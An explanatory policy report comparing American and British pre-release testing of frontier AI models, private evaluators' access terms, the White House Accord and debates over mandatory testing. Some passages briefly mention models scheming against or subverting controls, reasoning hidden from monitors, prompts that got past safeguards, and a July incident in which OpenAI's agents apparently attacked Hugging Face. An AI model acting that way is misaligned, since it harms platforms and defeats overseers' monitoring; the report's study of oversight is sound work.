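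The automated tests take a few days. If they show Alder answering questions about growing a pathogen about as well as a specialist, AISI would want its own experts to probe the model by hand, which adds a week or two. It might then study whether beginners do better with Alder's help than without it, which takes several weeks. Alder's developer has ten weeks before the public launch, so it can wait. AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have been too short for this kind of work.

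The American benchmark measures only hacking, so it would miss this result. US officials would learn about the pathogen only if CAISI tested for it under its own agreement, if the August framework's reportedly wider definition led reviewers to look for it, or if AISI or the developer told them.

AISI then gives the developer its findings, as the two institutes did before Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The developer needs the prompts that got past the safeguards, not just a verdict, so that it can train Alder to refuse similar ones or adjust a classifier to catch them. AISI probably does most of its practical good through this feedback, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its tests before release with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Alder's developer might fix the worst problems and ask AISI to test the model again, or it might dispute the finding about the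 pathogen and launch on 12 May anyway.

In that case AISI would have no formal power to act. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The institute could repeat its warning and take the matter to ministers, but they would have few tools of their own. Britain regulates AI according to how people use it. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists the relevant fields of law as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. A data protection regulator might, for example, act against a service that mishandled personal data, but no British law requires a model to pass an AISI test before launch.

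Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a legal commentary from September 2026, reports that the UK government has rejected a "kill switch" for turning off a model in an emergency. It does not give the government's reasons, but argues that such a switch could work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. That seems right for a model running on servers abroad, although Parliament could still pass a law allowing the government to order companies to stop offering the model to British customers.

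AISI does have some informal leverage. A company that released a model over AISI's objections and then suffered a serious incident would have to explain why it had ignored a government warning. Ministers can also threaten to legislate, and Narayan told Reuters that he would consider it if the voluntary arrangement stopped protecting the public. But companies have leverage over AISI too. A company that AISI embarrassed in public could withhold its next model, and the institute would lose access to the developer that worried it most. With a legal right of access, AISI would not have to weigh this risk before speaking out.

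Publication is the last step, and it is selective. AISI and its American counterpart published reports on individual models in 2024. In December 2025 AISI issued its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of evaluations of more than 30 models, including open-source ones. It presents aggregated results to illustrate broad trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Such results help readers judge how fast AI is advancing, but are much less useful for finding out whether Alder's developer acted on a warning about pathogens.

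DSIT's annual report gives the same number of models as the trends report, "more than 30", but covers a period that ended three months after the trends report came out, so the public cannot tell how many AISI tested in between. The total includes open-source models and does not separate tests before release from tests after it. It is also not comparable with the 40-odd assessments that the American centre had completed by May 2026, because AISI counted models, and a single model can go through several assessments.

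### The law that never reached Parliament

A statute could have given AISI the powers it lacks, and the Labour Party promised something of the kind before it won the 2024 election. Its manifesto referred to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes as an unkept promise. Starmer's government repeated the idea more cautiously in July 2024, in its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the laws that ministers plan to introduce. Ministers would "seek to establish" legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

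Neither passage mentions tests before launch, though compulsory testing was an obvious candidate for legislation because AISI was already testing models by agreement and a law could have made this compulsory. Ministers would have had to decide which models the duty covered, who could demand access to them, and whether a bad result could stop a launch. The last decision matters most for what kind of law it would have been, because a power to refuse a launch would have amounted to licensing, while a duty only to hand over models for testing would have left developers free to ignore the findings.

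The bill was repeatedly delayed. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece from March 2026, recalls talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024 and then of a consultation in the autumn of 2025. Neither had appeared about 20 months after the first speech, although the government had indicated that frontier AI needed new legislation. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill, and a law-firm summary, Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), calls substantive legislation on AI "conspicuous in its absence".

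The speech did promise another kind of AI testing. A planned Regulating for Growth Bill would create "sandboxes", controlled settings in which businesses can try new products under supervision. The government's briefing notes present sandboxes as a remedy where existing rules slow innovation. A hospital supplier might use one to try an AI product with patients, but a sandbox would not oblige OpenAI or Google to show anyone an unreleased model. Starmer resigned that summer without introducing the law on powerful models.

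LabourList blames competing priorities for the delay. A Computer Weekly article argues that ministers had accepted a false choice between innovation and regulation. The government argues that regulating AI by its uses lets companies innovate while existing regulators deal with the risks in their fields. The argument works reasonably well for a tool with one purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. It is less convincing for a frontier model, which may be dangerous because of an ability that the developer never meant to sell and that falls outside every regulator's field.

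The desire for investment may also help explain the missing bill. Britain wants the companies whose models AISI tests to build data centres there, and earlier in 2026 OpenAI pulled out of a planned campus with the British cloud provider Nscale, citing regulation and high energy costs. Narayan disputed that British rules and electricity prices were prohibitive. No account links the withdrawal to the missing bill, and energy may have been the larger problem. Still, wanting OpenAI's investment gives the government an obvious reason to hesitate before placing new duties on the company.

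Burnham's government has kept open the option of legislating but has not taken it up. A spokesperson said in September 2026 that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be enough. In an October speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He drew a parallel with the laws Parliament had passed to protect children in mills and factories, which he said achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors, to enforce them.

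Narayan told the story to show that laws need expert institutions behind them. Britain has the opposite problem, because it has inspectors at AISI without a law to back them. An expert institute is harder to set up quickly than a law, so it was sensible to start with one. Britain could also act sooner than most countries if Parliament decided to legislate. LabourList proposes making AISI the regulator. AISI still had no statutory powers over access as of the committee's November report, which lists this among ten gaps in Britain's safety framework.

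### The two schemes side by side

Parts of the American column rest on anonymous accounts of a framework that the White House has not published. The word "reportedly" marks them.

| | US 30-day framework | UK scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which authorises no mandatory licence | No statute; voluntary agreements between AISI and developers |
| What triggers a test | The NSA director designates a covered frontier model, and the developer offers access | The developer supplies a model under its agreement |
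| Who tests | Reportedly officials from several agencies; the NSA director decides which models count | AISI's technical staff, in the Cabinet Office |
| Risks covered | Hacking, on a classified benchmark; reportedly wider national security risks since August 2026 | Cyber, chemistry and biology, software and AI development, safeguards |
| Length of access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, with no minimum | No period in law; from about a week to several weeks, if the developer allows it |
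| Open models | Reportedly outside the framework | AISI includes them in its research where relevant |
| Publication | No duty to publish; the framework itself is secret | No legal duty; some reports on single models, and aggregated trends |
| Power after a bad result | None under section 3, though other laws still apply | None for AISI; it can advise the developer and ministers |

The schemes are nearly alike on the first and last rows. Neither can make a developer hand over a model or act on what testers find. Most of the differences follow from each government's reasons for testing. The American framework came from the security side of government, after Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials. It therefore tests hacking ability first, keeps its benchmark secret and leads into a release to defenders. AISI grew out of a summit on AI safety and works more like a research laboratory, covering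 a broader list of risks and publishing at least some of its results. A biologist worried about pathogens would learn more from AISI's publications, while a bank that wanted to fix its software before criminals got a new model would gain more from the American scheme, provided it was on the list of trusted partners.

AISI's closest American counterpart is CAISI, which also works through agreements with companies and looks at several kinds of risk. Some evaluators in the United States use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. The American government therefore has a civilian scheme similar to Britain's alongside a classified one, but the civilian scheme is small and the White House has been bringing it closer to itself. Britain has also moved its institute closer to the prime minister. In both countries, political advisers might soften a finding, and no statute protects the testers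 from this.

The greater difference is what each government can do when a developer refuses to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are American companies, and so is Google, which owns the London-based Google DeepMind. The US government can use powers outside section 3, as it did when it blocked access to Mythos in June 2026. A developer that turns down a voluntary request knows that the same government controls its exports and buys its products. The UK government has much less leverage. The committee says that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the advanced models. A British testing law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce on one that a company was still using privately in California.

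AISI also depends on the American government's consent. In the autumn of 2026, a White House request to developers interrupted its access for 17 days. The two governments also want different things from testing. Burnham hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, and his principles include independent verification, while President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's position is an advantage, because an institute that belongs to neither AI superpower could mediate impartially between them. Both sides would have to trust AISI's results, and at present it sees the leading American models early but the Chinese ones mostly after anyone can download them.

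## Outside auditors that developers admit by choice

Developers also invite private groups to examine their models. The best known are METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs of scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people who build and run it. These groups' agreements with each developer largely determine what they can examine and publish.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It added that, without technical standards, assessors designed their studies inconsistently.

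### From testing models to reading the company's files

In the oldest arrangement, which resembles a government test, outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of a model. OpenAI has allowed this since GPT-4. In 2026 METR published summaries of its pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than other recent OpenAI models. That is reassuring only if those models were safe enough, which the comparison can't establish.

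METR also checks companies' reasoning about risk. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR reviews parts of them. For a pilot review in October 2025, METR read an unredacted copy of the report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. In May 2026, METR disclosed that a later review had drawn on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can catch a weak argument or a gap in the evidence, but the company still chooses which argument to make.

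METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents its own assessment of AI agents that developers use in-house. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR also stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, though readers must take its word for this.

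They knew less about an exercise at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to study the company's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. Both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while only a broad summary was made public. The company could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. METR had accepted much weaker publication terms within months of its report on the four companies.

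### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that outsiders had tested most often, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months and can follow a model through training and internal use instead of receiving it shortly before launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his company's commitment on 12 September, promising evaluators access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

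Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private negotiations. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposals under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, such as control of their own findings and protection from retaliation.

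Anthropic had relaxed its terms by 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company will generally try to share design details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. METR does not share the team's work with its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

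Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at an intermediate level receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, but they lack METR's employee-like access. Anthropic has therefore largely kept Amodei's promise for METR, but not yet for SecureBio.

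OpenAI followed a month later with something narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company announced pilots with four groups:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run, but had proposed a broader survey.
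- Transluce, a non-profit research group, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions Apollo will investigate: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question matters because monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning and would probably miss a plan that did not appear there.

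According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI agrees which models, periods and questions Apollo can examine, and selects the employees Apollo can talk to. OpenAI can also withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain how any redactions limit them. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been down for a week, Apollo might check the system's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm the outage, Apollo could report the refusal.

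Altman pledged employee-level access, and this falls short of it. Thezvi points out that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled hearing evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to after Altman's public promise. OpenAI itself says it offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which supports the critics. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported a warning that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

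OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, so it may still do what Altman promised. It plans a second project with Transluce in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

### The White House Accord

Between the September pledges and these agreements, the Trump administration persuaded a larger group of companies to accept outside auditors in principle. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's centre.

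The Accord's commitments fit on one page and consist of four layers of control. The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed dates for the commitments, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Layer | What the companies committed to | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
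| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix what does not | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

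None of this has legal force. A company that hires no auditor by New Year will break a promise to the president but will not breach any new legal duty. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law "over time".

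The timetable is also tight for a real audit. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have a month before its board committee is due to meet. Transluce needs six weeks to study a single set of tests at OpenAI, and Apollo needs four months. At their first reviews, board committees can confirm that the company has an auditor, but they will probably have few findings to discuss.

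The Accord doesn't define what the auditor should measure the company against. A firm that only confirmed that a monitoring team existed could call its work an audit, and so could one that spent weeks trying to get a rogue agent past the monitors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single method, and that the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Crowell & Moring add that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

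Published summaries of the Accord also mention no right for the auditor to see training records, interview staff or test unreleased models, so each company can presumably negotiate this access, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. The auditor is to report to the board committee, but the summaries mention no right for the government or the public to read the reports.

It is also unclear what would count as compliance. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November pilots support its commitments under the Accord. But those pilots concentrate on alignment and the systems that monitor it, while the Accord's controls also cover biological and chemical risks. An auditor who checked only what the pilots cover would miss part of the first layer.

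The board committee could have real influence if it can delay a release. OpenAI has a safety and security committee, and one of its members, Zico Kolter, said in court testimony that it had twice formally asked to delay a model and had met no resistance. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but noted that there were few details about when and why the committee had stepped in. An auditor's warning would be more likely to influence a committee that had used such a power before.

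### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Under both the pledges and the Accord, the company being audited picks its auditor. In many commercial audits the company also pays the fee, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. Critics of Anthropic's scheme draw a parallel with conflicts of interest in accountancy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

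METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Its money comes from individuals, foundations and public bodies, including AISI, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But it still needs companies to give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In their report on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and Redwood stood by their findings. But they said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

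Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that Faculty may meet this standard, but a sceptical reader would want to see the contract. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before the pilot, and Goodfire declined.

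Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank cannot replace them with a friendlier team, whereas Anthropic can decline to renew METR's access.

### Grading and accrediting the auditors

The most developed set of remedies comes from Brundage and colleagues, published in January 2026, before the pledges and the Accord. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. They regard this as the most rigorous auditing done at the time and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading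 developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

The developer of Alder, the invented model from the earlier examples, might claim that it monitors every agent its staff use. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring system that the company provided and report how often it caught bad behaviour. An AAL-2 auditor might also compare the monitor's records with the company's computing logs, ask engineers whether some teams had switched it off, and find out who in management read its alerts. Only the AAL-2 auditor would be likely to discover that the monitor worked well but covered half the company. If both auditors reported only that the company had been "audited",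 a customer or insurer could not tell which kind of audit it had received.

METR's access to systems and staff at Anthropic appears to go beyond AAL-1, though nobody has formally graded the arrangement. OpenAI's pilots are harder to classify because they include access to unreleased models but are too narrow in scope to judge the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors, with graded certificates and a body to oversee it. The body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period when moving to or from a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around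 for a lenient auditor. Among the states that have begun to legislate, Illinois requires safety audits and California is creating a process for validating auditors.

Strict rules would be difficult to apply soon because few organisations can carry out audits. A waiting period would keep experienced former employees of developers out of auditing for a time, and a ban on working for two companies at once would limit each evaluator to one client. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles better than almost anyone, but their organisations also stand to gain influence if audits become standard.

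The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. One possibility is a pooled fund. Developers, insurers and philanthropists would contribute to it, and an independent body would use the money to pay auditors and would assign them to companies. Auditors would then lose no income by reporting bad news. Donations already give METR some of this independence, but a company can still choose METR or turn it away. A pooled fund would remove that choice only if its members agreed to accept whichever auditor it sent and to open their files to that auditor.

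## Three views on whether voluntary testing is enough

Government testers, embedded evaluators and the Accord's auditors all need the developer's consent. The White House and, so far, the British government consider consent an adequate basis for testing. Some researchers would keep the schemes voluntary but let outsiders check how they work. A group of lawmakers in Washington and two parliamentary committees in London want a law that developers cannot opt out of. These positions overlap, and several of the people and companies involved changed their minds during 2026.

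### Keep it voluntary

The British government's argument for voluntary testing rests mostly on its access to models. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a committee of MPs and peers that AISI was "unparalleled globally in its access to models pre-deployment", according to the UK Parliament's transcript. When a member asked about giving the institute a statutory footing, he said he had seen no reason to think a new design would improve this access, but he would keep the question under review.

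Narayan did not explain why a law would not help. A likely reason is that some of the most useful things a developer can offer are hard to require by law. Parliament could order a company to hand over a model, but it would have more trouble ordering the company's engineers to help work out why the model keeps failing a task, or to mention a weakness that nobody has asked about. A company may do both if it sees the testers as collaborators, but if it is complying with a legal duty, it may do only what its lawyers say is required.

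Ministers also point to what testing has achieved. In a Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the government said that AISI's work was "not academic", because its findings were helping to strengthen safeguards in real use. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that three regulators had admitted they could not keep a new AI product off the market. He replied that much of British regulation deals with harm after the event, and that AISI let the government assess the most acute dangers beforehand, so on this view the institute already does what a new law would be meant to do.

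In Washington the main concern is speed. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* reports that President Trump postponed his executive order in May because he feared for the American lead over China, and that he dismissed calls for a slowdown in September on similar grounds. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told him, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." Both men were talking about slowing AI development as a whole. A test that lasts a few weeks is a much smaller imposition, and their argument applies to it only if the test delays a launch.

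The argument about defenders fits testing better. Trusted partners such as hospitals and banks get a model only after the government's review, so a longer review delays a tool that could find flaws in their systems. A 90-day review would make them wait two months longer than a 30-day one. The tools do seem useful. Infosecurity Magazine reports that British officials used frontier AI in internal exercises to find more than 400 software flaws in public-sector systems, and then patched them. It is harder to say how much harm a month's wait would have done, because that depends on whether attackers already had something as good.

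Some in the security industry also dislike regulation more generally. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks said in October that building resilience "isn't about imposing heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". She was responding to British plans on cyber defence and incident reporting, so her remark is weak evidence of the industry's view of a law on model testing.

Opponents of legislation also fear that fixed rules will quickly become outdated. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) point out in *AI & Human Rights* that developers keep updating a model after its launch. A law written for one finished product would therefore soon fit badly. AISI can rewrite its tests whenever models change, without waiting for Parliament.

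This position depends on developers continuing to cooperate even when it disadvantages them. The best reply is that they can stop cooperating for reasons unrelated to safety. Seven months after Narayan praised AISI's access, a request from the White House interrupted it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the companies' goodwill was "no longer certain". A British statute might not have prevented the interruption, because American companies would have had to choose between British law and the wishes of their own government. But a legal duty need not replace cooperation, since a developer required to provide basic access could still offer more.

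British ministers defend the voluntary arrangement less firmly than they did at the start of the year. When a parliamentary question in October 2025 asked the government to assess how mandatory testing would affect risks to the public, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered only by describing AISI's voluntary work. By September 2026 he was saying that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences, according to Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. That month Narayan (2026) also told the Commons business committee in a letter that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

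His October speech included the non-binding plea "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, complained that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

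OpenAI and Anthropic both indicated support for the voluntary American system in May, but have since moved towards mandatory rules. By September OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules for the largest AI companies, with independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Dario Amodei's November essay on pacing AI development proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

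TechRadar notes that OpenAI has an interest here, since rich companies can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals. Even so, these statements weaken the claim that a law would drive away the companies whose cooperation matters most. But a company can favour a law in general and still oppose a clause that would delay its next model.

### Keep it voluntary but open it up

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, accepts the executive order's aims and does not call for compulsory testing. She objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard for covered models, and more broadly that outsiders have to take the government's judgements on trust. She thinks the public should not have to accept what AI systems produce on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

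She proposes independent assessors and published criteria for trusted partners, but developers could still decline testing. The research centres she has in mind as assessors have contracts that restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on developers' money. She answers the complaint that another layer of review takes time by noting that these centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

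In Britain, the public often cannot find out whether a company has let AISI test a particular model. Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model. When asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". This policy may have good commercial reasons, but it also makes it easier for a company to stop cooperating without the public finding out.

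Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry more about the institute's dependence on a few companies. They want AISI to help build a British industry of independent evaluators. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry's standard tool, and the institute could help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK's national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet them. AISI could also research topics that others have neglected, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

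Much of this work would depend less on any single developer. For instance, an electricity company could hire a certified firm to test a product before installing it, and the firm would not need early access to an unreleased model. But by then the model would be on sale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that shifting the emphasis away from pre-release testing would free up AISI's staff, so part of their solution is to do less of the testing whose future is in dispute. They also accept that building up an industry would take AISI beyond its present remit and require a political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

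Public funding gives an institute a clear advantage as an outside assessor. The Mint article argues that AISI has no commercial conflicts of interest and, being in London, keeps some distance from Silicon Valley. It also reports that strict non-disclosure agreements bind the institute's employees, who discuss their worries only in private. Financial independence from developers therefore does not by itself keep the public well informed.

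Prime Minister Andy Burnham has adopted some of these ideas. The four safeguards he put to MPs on 30 November included letting independent experts assess how well companies manage their risks, and he offered AISI's help with this. According to IBTimes UK, the institute is also expected to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But Burnham also wants to require developers to report incidents and be open about risks, so he may end up closer to those who favour compulsion.

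Reformers of this kind are counting on developers and agencies to respond to outside criticism that they are free to ignore. This expectation has some basis, since developers have fixed faults that testers showed them in private, and a bank choosing between two models might well prefer the one with a credible outside assessment.

Because testing is voluntary, a developer can retaliate against openness by withholding its next model from testing. More openness could therefore make reports more candid but reduce the number of models they cover.

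This objection applies to some of the reformers' proposals more than others. Without new legislation, the government could publish the criteria by which a water company qualifies for early access and have an outsider check whether the NSA's benchmark measures what it should. Both steps would place almost no burden on developers. The government would risk losing access to models if it published results that named them.

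### Make it compulsory

Advocates of mandatory testing object that under every scheme described so far, a developer can decline to take part, or take part and ignore the findings. Hatheway (2026) made the second objection in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a month before Trump signed the order: "Merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight." She saw nothing in AI equivalent to the clinical trials that regulators require for medicines. She was also suspicious of a review designed with the industry's help and staffed by intelligence agencies, so a law that only made the current US scheme mandatory would probably not satisfy her.

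On 10 November, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican colleague, introduced a bill that would require developers to let the NSA review their most powerful models before release. Gottheimer said a week later that the aim was "to make sure we're actually looking at these models before they're deployed". According to MeriTalk, he argued that private testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is strongest where testers need secret knowledge, such as how a hostile state attacks a power grid.

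Gottheimer said in September that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Its review period would be 30 days, the same as the voluntary framework's maximum, although the government could extend it once. A law would also apply equally to competitors subject to American law, so a developer would no longer lose customers to one of them that skipped the review.

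The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October, and then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

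The developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, companies apply different safety thresholds and each decides whether its own models meet them. If AISI found that two companies' models could guide a beginner through the same step in growing a pathogen, one company might postpone its launch and the other might add a filter and go ahead, without either breaking its own standards.

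The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats this as a question of who has the right to decide. Its November report says that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The committee also answers the economic argument by saying that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It says AI could add up to £400 billion a year to output after ten years, though this is not an estimate of what a safety law would add.

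The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, reached a similar conclusion in September for a different reason. British law mostly applies to AI once it is in use, so it places more responsibility on users than on designers. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

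Sobel also argued against waiting for the technology to settle down. In a field that moves this fast, he said, waiting means noticing growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

Some of his committee's case concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions influenced by AI. These have little to do with testing frontier models, since a test for hacking or pathogens would not cover them. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the data protection regulator told the committee the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". One could accept this and still think that nobody in Britain has adequate powers over an unreleased model.

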